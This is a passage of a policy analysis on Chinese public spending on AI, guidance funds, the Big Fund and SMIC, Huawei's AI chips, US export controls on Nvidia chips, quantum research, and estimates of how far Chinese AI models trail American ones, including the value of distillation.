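ITIF's *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* (2026) takes a third position, that more federal money is necessary but not sufficient. ITIF wants Washington to concentrate research on the industries that matter most for national power and to make sure that firms in the United States benefit. That would bring American policy closer to China's and increase the government direction that Pielke considers a source of instability.

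### The plans for AI

None of these totals shows how much China spends on AI. The statistics bureau breaks down research spending by industry, region and type, but has no category for AI. The closest category in its 2024 figures is the manufacture of computers, communications and other electronic equipment, at 478 billion yuan. This includes phones and televisions but excludes software companies.

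China's main AI strategy dates from July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan. It set the goal of leading the world in AI research and applications by 2030, with targets for the core AI industry's annual sales of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan had no overall budget. Ministries were to pay for research through existing grant programmes, while local governments were to attract companies with subsidies, land and investment funds. Officials also chose a "national team" of companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and gave each a field to lead.

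A plan like this works partly by showing ambitious local officials what the central government wants. Early in 2018, for instance, planners announced a $2.1 billion AI industrial park in Beijing's Mentougou district. Foreign estimates of Chinese AI spending often include such announcements, though much of the money is for land and buildings and may come from companies. The plan is also hard to judge by its sales targets, because the AI industry grew quickly in countries without such a plan.

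The "AI Plus" initiative, which Premier Li Qiang introduced in March 2024, promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for spreading AI through six areas, including science, industry and public services. Adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) is meant to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This initiative has no headline budget either. State-owned companies, hospitals and city governments spend much of the money on AI products and record it as ordinary purchases. It is too early to say whether these purchases are useful, and an adoption target can tempt officials to buy software that nobody needs. If AI Plus works, it could give China a lead in the use of AI even without the best model.

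AI is also a priority in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In March, science minister Yin Hejun listed it among the fields for new national research projects, along with chips, quantum technology, biomanufacturing, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion. *【兩會焦點】科技部部長陰和俊：去年基礎研究投入佔比創歷史新高* (2026), etnet's report of his remarks, gives no sums for any of them. According to ChinaTechNews, the government wants total research spending to grow by at least 7 percent a year. This would bring it to about 5.5 trillion yuan in 2030. The target is lower than the 10 percent annual growth of the previous five years, and most of the money would have to come from companies.

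### Guidance funds

Guidance funds have the largest figures of any funding instrument, and those figures are easy to misread. A ministry or city puts public money into a fund and invites state-owned companies, banks and private investors to add more. A manager then buys shares in companies in the chosen industries. The money is an investment rather than a grant, because the fund can sell its shares and recover the money if a company does well.

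The announced size of a government guidance fund is a fundraising target. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a Georgetown University study, counted 1,741 of these funds in early 2020. Their combined target was about 11 trillion yuan, but they had raised less than half of that, and some of the money raised had not yet been invested for lack of a suitable company.

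Lynch's estimate of $912 billion for 2000 to 2023 averages $38 billion a year across all industries, far less than private investors put into American AI in 2025. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, with money from the national chip fund. Later that year, Beijing launched a venture capital fund meant to attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other technologies. Both funds plan to use their capital over many years.

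*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares Chinese government funds with private ones. The government funds invested across more of the country and chose AI companies that looked weaker at the time, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors also tended to follow government funds into a company, especially when the company had looked weak and the fund belonged to its home city.

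The result has two possible explanations. Local officials may know things about nearby companies that distant investors don't, and so fund good companies that those investors would miss. Or private investors may follow government money because they expect companies with official backing to win contracts and permits. Faster growth fits both explanations, and the support could have helped the companies grow without making them any better at AI.

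In January 2025 China's State Council changed the rules for local government funds in response to waste. Cities had been using the funds to lure companies away from each other, which moves factories around without adding much to the national economy. The council told local governments to stop setting up funds for this purpose and to avoid duplicating each other's investments. It also told them to tolerate some failures, because officials who fear punishment for a loss will avoid young companies.

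### Subsidised computing

Local governments also help AI companies pay for compute. Under a voucher scheme, a company rents chips from an approved data centre and the city pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of such vouchers in July 2025. The sum is useful to start-ups but small compared with the cost of building large data centres. An advantage of vouchers is that the city pays only when a company has a use for the chips.

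Subsidies for construction don't have that advantage. MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* (2025) described a rush of local governments and inexperienced investors into the data centre business after 2022, and cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing resources were idle. Some developers had been more interested in cheap land and electricity than in customers, and some centres had locations or equipment that suited few users. The estimate is rough, and many of the centres may have found customers since, because demand for AI has grown a great deal. But spending on data centres in that period overstates the compute that Chinese AI companies were using.

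### What the leading companies owe to the state

Public money was probably not the main source of Chinese success in AI. Some of the best companies received a lot of it, but most of the well-known ones grew on private capital.

DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025, got its money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also ran. Alibaba paid for its own models with money from its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That is about 127 billion yuan a year, a third of what the central government spent on all science and technology in 2025. Alibaba was also a large early investor in Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

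Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has had more state support. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and in March 2025 it took investments from funds owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It also had private backers, including Alibaba and Tencent, and it raised money through a Hong Kong stock listing in January 2026.

Counting investors leaves out other kinds of state support. DeepSeek hired many of its researchers from Chinese public universities, and the state also builds power grids and keeps several American competitors out of the Chinese market. This support may well matter more than guidance funds, though nobody has a good way to estimate its monetary value. Reif and Burrows want this kind of support from Washington when they defend university funding. China's experience is therefore better evidence for paying to train researchers than for matching China's investment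 funds dollar for dollar.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimates that the Chinese government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research in 2018, less than the tens of billions some American officials were citing at the time. In June 2025, Bank of America analysts expected Chinese governments to invest up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) in AI that year.

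Spending grew between those years, but the two estimates also cover different things. Acharya and Arnold estimated research spending, while the bank estimated capital spending, which includes data centres and power supply. Other estimates add guidance funds at their announced size, or count all spending by state-owned companies as public. Analysts must also decide whether a robot factory or a surveillance camera counts as AI, and guess at military research because China publishes almost nothing about it. Converting the total into dollars at PPP rather than market exchange rates can nearly double it.

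A large estimate of Chinese public spending can be accurate and still be a poor measure of the threat to the American lead, because money for cameras, office parks and half-empty data centres does little for frontier models. The smaller sum spent on researchers and working chips would be more useful to know, but China does not publish it.

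## State money in chips and quantum computing

The results of Chinese state investment are easier to judge in chips than in AI models, because the main fund has a known size and outsiders can examine the products. So far, state investment has produced large manufacturers but no replacement for American AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

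### How companies make an AI chip

Chipmaking starts with design, where Brookings still considers the United States the clear leader. Nvidia designs its chips in California and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to manufacture them. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, to make them.

A factory builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch material away or deposit more. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength 14 times as long. The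 factories therefore have to print the finest patterns in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce defects.

Defects lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a wafer holds 60 large chips, a factory with an 80 percent yield gets 48 good ones and one with a 30 percent yield gets 18, for about the same cost. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* puts the yield at 20 to 40 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, a generation of manufacturing that TSMC introduced in 2018. ChoZan is a consultancy, and SMIC does not publish its yields, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

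Finally, the processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Without HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM.

### China's national chip fund

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is China's best-known guidance fund. It buys shares in chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state-owned companies and state banks.

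| Phase | Started | Capital | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 | 139bn yuan ($23bn) | Chip factories |
| 2 | 2019 | 204bn yuan ($29bn) | Factories, equipment and materials |
| 3 | 2024 | 344bn yuan ($48bn) | Equipment, materials and chips for AI |

*Registered capital, with dollar amounts at the exchange rates of the time.*

The three phases add up to about $100 billion, but the third will invest its capital over many years. The total also leaves out city and provincial funds, cheap loans and tax breaks.

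China missed the early targets by a wide margin. The fund was meant to help China make 40 percent of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026). The market research firm IC Insights put the share for 2020 at about 16 percent, and foreign-owned factories in China made more than half of that.

Some of the money was also misused. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group whose memory business the fund had backed, received a suspended death sentence in 2025 for embezzlement and other crimes. Local governments also backed projects that failed. In Wuhan, the company HSMC planned a 128 billion yuan factory for advanced chips, but it ran out of money and closed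 in 2021 without producing any.

Yet several companies that the fund supported became serious manufacturers. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022, using DUV machines. In June 2026 the Big Fund became its third-largest shareholder after a record buyout on Shanghai's Star Market (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). How much of SMIC's progress was due to the fund is hard to tell, because American export controls also helped. Huawei used to buy its best chips from TSMC, and when the US stopped those sales, SMIC gained a large customer with no other supplier to turn to.

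The memory chip maker CXMT is probably the best example of patient state investment paying off. In 2016 the city of Hefei set up an investment vehicle with 10 million yuan for the company, which had no products or customers. The city committed far more in 2017, when it took responsibility for raising four-fifths of an 18 billion yuan project. In the summer of 2026 CXMT raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock market, according to *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*, by the Shanghai outlet City News Service. The outlet argues that China's advantage comes more from being a patient shareholder than from spending more.

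### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei now claims to outsell Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admits that each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's best.

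The Ascend 950PR falls between Nvidia's H100 (2022) and H200 (2023), according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors, and Huawei says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000. CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. That is less of a problem in China than in a country short of electricity, but plentiful electricity does not help if the factories can't make enough chips.

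Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Chinese chips are more competitive for running AI models than for training them. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, while Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia for training. Huawei has moved up the launch of its next chip to early 2027 and promises that each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the one before.

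Forecasts of Huawei's output seem to conflict. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, an assumption it considered very generous. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

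Much of the difference arises because SemiAnalysis estimated how many processors SMIC could make, while Epoch AI also accounted for the supply of fast memory, without which a processor is of little use for AI. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit on Huawei today. Its 4 percent estimate includes foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, as well as slower substitutes. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Wafer capacity alone is therefore a poor guide to how soon China could do without American chips.

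### Progress in lithography

China's equipment makers are strong in etching and deposition but weak in lithography. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), they aim to make five DUV lithography machines a year, while ASML makes about 130. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had begun limited production of immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC needs for its most advanced chips. Nobody yet knows whether the Chinese machines can run accurately day and night for years, as a factory requires.

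EUV is much further away. James reports that China has a prototype machine, but that it has made no chips. In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited, but did not switch on, a light source that it says produces over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts commercial use three to five years away, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. ASML had a source of about 10 watts in 2007, and chipmakers did not use EUV in mass production until about 2019. China may be quicker because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it. But the 15 watts probably refers to the light where it is created, before most of it is lost on the way to the wafer, so Langdao may be further behind than the comparison with ASML suggests.

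### The CHIPS and Science Act

US companies designed the best chips but depended on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, $11 billion for chip research and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in factories. The act itself appropriated the money for the chip subsidies, but it only authorised the science budgets, which Congress never fully funded.

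The US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion, and the company began making advanced chips in Arizona around the end of 2024. Intel was awarded up to $7.9 billion but struggled to find outside customers for its factories. The subsidies helped bring manufacturing to the United States, though companies would have built some of these factories anyway. American AI chips still depended on South Korean memory and on Asian plants that join the memory to the processor.

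In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. Congress kept it and raised its tax credit for chip factories to 35 percent. In August the administration converted Intel's unpaid subsidies into a stake of about a tenth of the company, which is much closer to Chinese practice than the original grants were. It also took back $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national centre for chip research. The United States therefore cut support for shared research while giving companies more help to build factories.

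### Export controls and their gaps

In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines for making them. Nvidia then made slower versions for Chinese customers. New rules in October 2023 covered those chips too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has limited computing power but fast memory. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls, which is one reason Huawei now has so little of it.

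The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In August it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip there in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power.

According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rules for the H200 capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers, barred sales that would reduce the supply available to those customers, and required an American laboratory to test the chips. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China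 despite US approval*, Trump never approved Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips.

Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries remained negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Most of the chips in Hong Kong can't have been part of that quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price.

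On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason. China had already largely refused to accept deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in data centres abroad. The controls covered the sale of chips to Chinese companies but seemed to allow such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals, which surprised many companies.

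In mid-November 2026, the department released a rule meant to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule aims to prevent Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around the controls (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than the equivalent of roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need licences to send certain advanced computing products to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

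The new limits depend heavily on data centres identifying their customers honestly, since a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. Beijing has promised countermeasures, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the limits could strain relations after Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

### How selling chips can shrink a lead

A country can invest more and still lose part of its lead if it sells its rival the products of that investment. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. Over the next year the United States adds 50 units and China makes 5, which keeps the American lead at ten to one, or 150 to 15. If China also buys 15 units from Nvidia, it has 30, and the lead falls to five to one. The United States adds 50 units in both cases, and Nvidia earns more in the second. If those 15 units would otherwise have gone to American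 companies, the United States has only 135, and the lead falls to 4.5 to one. The supply condition on H200 sales was meant to keep exports from reducing American companies' supply, but it did nothing about the compute China gains by buying the chips.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that refusing to sell chips to China was itself a retreat. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January that limited H200 sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

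The case for selling Nvidia chips to China depends largely on software. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei's means rewriting code and dealing with unfamiliar faults. If Chinese engineers can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei gets less money and fewer bug reports to help it improve. Washington could also cut off the supply if China still depended on Nvidia in a crisis. Chinese developers still train models on Nvidia chips four years after the first export controls, which suggests that this dependence is slow to break.

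But sales of American chips do not necessarily take customers from Huawei. Xu says Chinese demand already exceeds what Huawei can supply, so a company that buys an H200 may have more compute while Huawei still sells all its chips to other buyers. Beijing can also limit imports, as it did with the H20 and the H200. It can let in enough American chips to train good models and keep the rest of the market for Huawei, so China gets much of the benefit of the chips without depending on them heavily.

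The Council on Foreign Relations favours keeping the export controls because Huawei is so far behind. A long-term drawback is that the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to support domestic suppliers. But Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips in 2014, and its import limits suggest it would continue even if Washington lifted every restriction. Selling chips to keep China dependent on them would therefore speed up its AI development in the next few years, and Beijing is determined to avoid that dependence.

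### Quantum spending and the $15 billion figure

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of very small systems, such as single particles of light, to process, send or measure information. Politicians often say the Chinese government has put about $15 billion into it. The consulting firm McKinsey helped spread this figure by listing $15.3 billion of announced Chinese public funding, several times what it listed for the United States.

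The $15 billion figure appears to come from reports from around 2017 about a national quantum laboratory in Hefei. They described initial funding of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and a possible eventual total of 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). Other reports put the laboratory's cost at $10 billion. Neither figure is a record of money spent, and China publishes no total for quantum research that could confirm either one. The $15 billion is best read as a rough guess at what China might have planned to spend over an unknown number of years.

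American figures are more certain. Federal spending on quantum research rose from about $450 million in 2019 to about $1 billion a year by 2022. Spending $15 billion evenly over five years would put China's annual budget at three times that level, while spending it over fifteen years would make the two equal. Neither comparison includes companies, where the United States has a clear advantage. Google, IBM and many start-ups are building quantum computers, while Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum laboratories in 2023 and 2024 and donated the equipment to public institutions.

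### Quantum communication and quantum computing

A US congressional commission concluded in November 2025 that China "leads the world in quantum communications" and is making rapid progress in quantum computing, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Steadfast state support is key to China winning tech race with US*. The two fields are largely separate in practice.

Quantum communication mostly means sending encryption keys as single particles of light. Intercepting the particles disturbs them, which the users can detect. China launched the first satellite for quantum communication experiments in 2016 and opened a 2,000-kilometre fibre link between Beijing and Shanghai a year later. State money worked well here because the government could order the network and be its main customer. China does lead in this technology, but the lead may not be worth much, and the United States was not trying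 very hard to build the same thing. The National Security Agency advises against using the technology for sensitive government systems and prefers new mathematical codes that run on ordinary computers.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A large quantum computer should be far faster than any ordinary machine at a few kinds of problem, such as simulating molecules or breaking some common codes. The main obstacle is that qubits make frequent errors. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable logical qubit. This only helps if the physical qubits make few enough errors to begin with, because otherwise adding more of them makes the errors worse.

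In December 2024 Google showed that its 105-qubit Willow chip had passed that point. Each time its researchers enlarged the logical qubit by one step, the error rate fell by a factor of about 2.1. A team at the University of Science and Technology of China, in Hefei, reported the same kind of result a year later, with a factor of 1.4. China is therefore about a year behind Google on this test, and further behind in quality, because with a smaller factor a useful machine would need many more qubits. This compares only one laboratory from each country, however, and other American companies are building quantum computers from trapped atoms instead of superconducting circuits.

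Today's quantum computers contribute almost nothing to AI. No company is known to have trained a frontier model on one. Training repeats simple arithmetic on enormous amounts of data, which suits quantum computers poorly because they load data slowly and have too few reliable qubits to do much with it. Future machines might help AI indirectly, for instance by producing accurate data about molecules. For now, researchers are using AI to improve quantum computers by finding and correcting qubit errors. A Chinese lead in quantum computing would matter for code-breaking and chemistry long before it affected which country had the best AI models.

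### When state money closes a gap

State money has worked best in China where a company could buy most of what it needed and then improve through practice. Ordinary memory chips are a good example, because their designs were well understood, foreign suppliers sold the machines, and customers would buy from a newcomer if the price was low enough. CXMT mainly needed an owner willing to accept years of losses while it learned, and it found one in the city of Hefei.

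EUV lithography is harder because China can't buy a working machine to learn from. It has to develop the light source, mirrors and control systems together, and a fault in any of them stops the machine. A larger budget can pay for several attempts at once, but some of the work has to happen in sequence. Competitors also keep improving, so if a Chinese machine matched ASML's 2019 model in 2032, SMIC would still be well behind TSMC.

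Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei shows both patterns in one product. Epoch expects Chinese production of HBM to grow enough by 2030 to ease the memory shortage, but it expects Huawei's processors to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's because Nvidia can use manufacturing processes that Huawei can't. The forecast assumes that the controls on equipment hold. If Washington and its allies relaxed them, China's investment in factories would start to produce results much sooner, even if the United States were spending more on chips than ever.

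## How far Chinese models are behind, and how much they depend on American ones

China's best AI models are much closer to America's than its chips are. Most estimates from 2026 put the models between four and nine months behind. Many American officials and companies say Chinese developers stay this close by copying American models, while others give more credit to Chinese engineering. If copying is the main reason, an American slowdown would slow China too, which would weaken the third step of the argument for staying ahead.

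### DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, only months earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed that training R1 cost just $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's compute at about a tenth of o1's, though the figure for o1 is a guess. When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* put the American lead at seven months. It added that V4's low price hardly mattered while DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve many customers.

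Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model performed near the frontier and cost about 40 percent less than its American rivals. K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reported that it ranked ninth two months later because four American companies had released better models.

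Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, followed in August with GLM-5.3. Epoch AI put the model six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Companies release models every few months, so the gap narrows suddenly after a strong Chinese release and widens again after the next American one. Headlines from July and September 2026 could therefore suggest opposite trends even if neither country's rate of progress had changed.

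### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese model so far and calculate how long ago the leading American model was still at that level. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. Chinese models took first place in some other rankings during that time, but American companies built every model that led this index.

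Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scored 146.8, so by this comparison China was eight months behind in mid-December. That estimate is imprecise because Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the score of OpenAI's best model that December. The average gap over three years is more reliable.

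The index also dates models by their public release, which probably makes the American lead look too small. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. Counting from the announcement would widen the gap in the example from eight months to nearly 12, though the version OpenAI first showed was not identical to the one it released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that models held back inside American companies add about two months to the lead. Chinese companies tend to release their models quickly, so the same correction would be smaller for them.

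Epoch has also published a shorter average lag of about three months for open-weight models. That figure includes American models such as Meta's Llama, which were often the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. Today nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are not, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are now much the same.

Qi and many others cite a 2.7 percent gap between the top American and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford's AI Index. It compares the models' ratings on the Arena leaderboard, where the gap was 17 percent in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. Arena's users read two anonymous answers to a question and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a rating like a chess player's. If the leading model has 1,500 points, 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means users prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time.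 The scale has no natural zero, so a percentage of it has little meaning. Many questions are also easy enough for both models to answer well, so a small gap on Arena could hide a much larger one in difficult work, such as programming for hours without help.

Governments have mostly tested whether models can attack computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched American models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. The tests ranged from finding security flaws to carrying out longer attacks independently, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*. A joint American and British assessment placed Moonshot's K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, though Moonshot says the model is comparable to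 the best American ones, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. These results are more useful than Arena votes for judging danger, but they cover only cyber capabilities.

All of these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that how long China will need to reach today's American level is a separate and harder question. The two numbers are equal only if China takes as long as the US did to make the same progress.

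In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. At the time, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Only part of that difference is new, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models and revealed a difference the old tests had missed.

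Predictions that China was about to catch up have a poor record so far. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected it to do so in 2025, but on Epoch's index it did not. His main point was that matching the best model would matter less than having enough chips to run it for millions of users, and the American advantage in chips is greater than in models.

### Three compute ratios

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese laboratories. According to ChinaTalk, this estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, uses a ratio of about nine to one for total American and Chinese AI compute, and about 3.5 to one for a leading American laboratory and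 its Chinese counterpart.

The national ratio is the best guide to how much AI each country can use. If both had equally good models, Americans could run about nine times as many copies of them in offices, laboratories or the armed forces. The ratio between two laboratories is a better guide to the speed of research. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers often have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next.

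People easily confuse these figures. 80,000 Hours applies the ratio of 16 to the two countries, nearly double Parrack's estimate. A country's total includes chips outside the main laboratories, and in China some of those are in the half-empty data centres that local governments subsidised. The ratio also depends on which companies are compared. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax combined. The gap would be much smaller for a rich company such as Alibaba.

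### IFP's estimate of what distillation is worth

IFP estimated that China would be about 13 months behind the US if it could not learn from American models. According to ChinaTalk, IFP reached this figure by converting the ratio of 16 into time, using the past relationship between compute and capability.

A sixteenfold increase is four doublings, so each doubling of compute corresponds to a little over three months of progress. This implies that frontier models improve as if their compute grew about thirteenfold every year. That is plausible if, each year, the physical compute used in training grows about fourfold and better methods make each chip about three times as effective. The estimate also assumes that the past relationship still holds and that Chinese laboratories use their compute in much the same way as American ones.

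IFP then estimated, largely from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. At the same conversion rate, that equals two doublings of compute, so distillation would help a Chinese laboratory as much as having four times its actual compute. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to the seven months that Epoch measured.

The result depends heavily on the first number. Applying IFP's rate to Parrack's ratios gives much shorter leads:

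| Compute ratio | What it compares | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | Top American laboratories and Chinese laboratories | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | The United States and China | 10 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart | 6 months |

*The first row is IFP's estimate. The other two extend its rate of 3.25 months per doubling to Parrack's ratios.*

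If the ratio were 3.5, compute would account for almost the whole observed gap, leaving nothing for distillation to explain. But the higher ratio is probably more accurate for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, start-ups that have built some of China's best models. By Epoch's figures, Z.ai's spending is less than a tenth of Anthropic's.

The evidence for the second number is weaker. In the R1 experiments, DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from R1, its large model. One with about a fifth of R1's active parameters scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 percent for R1, but only 49.1 percent on a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5 percent for R1. The savings in compute were therefore large in mathematics and modest in science. DeepSeek also had full access to R1's reasoning, whereas a company distilling an American model usually doesn't have full access to that model's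 reasoning.

Epoch AI concluded from similar evidence that distillation probably makes compute go several times as far, but not ten times. That fits IFP's estimate of four times, although both estimates rely on the same R1 results. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic claims that blocking both distillation and illegal access to chips could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months, though it competes with the Chinese companies and would benefit from both measures.

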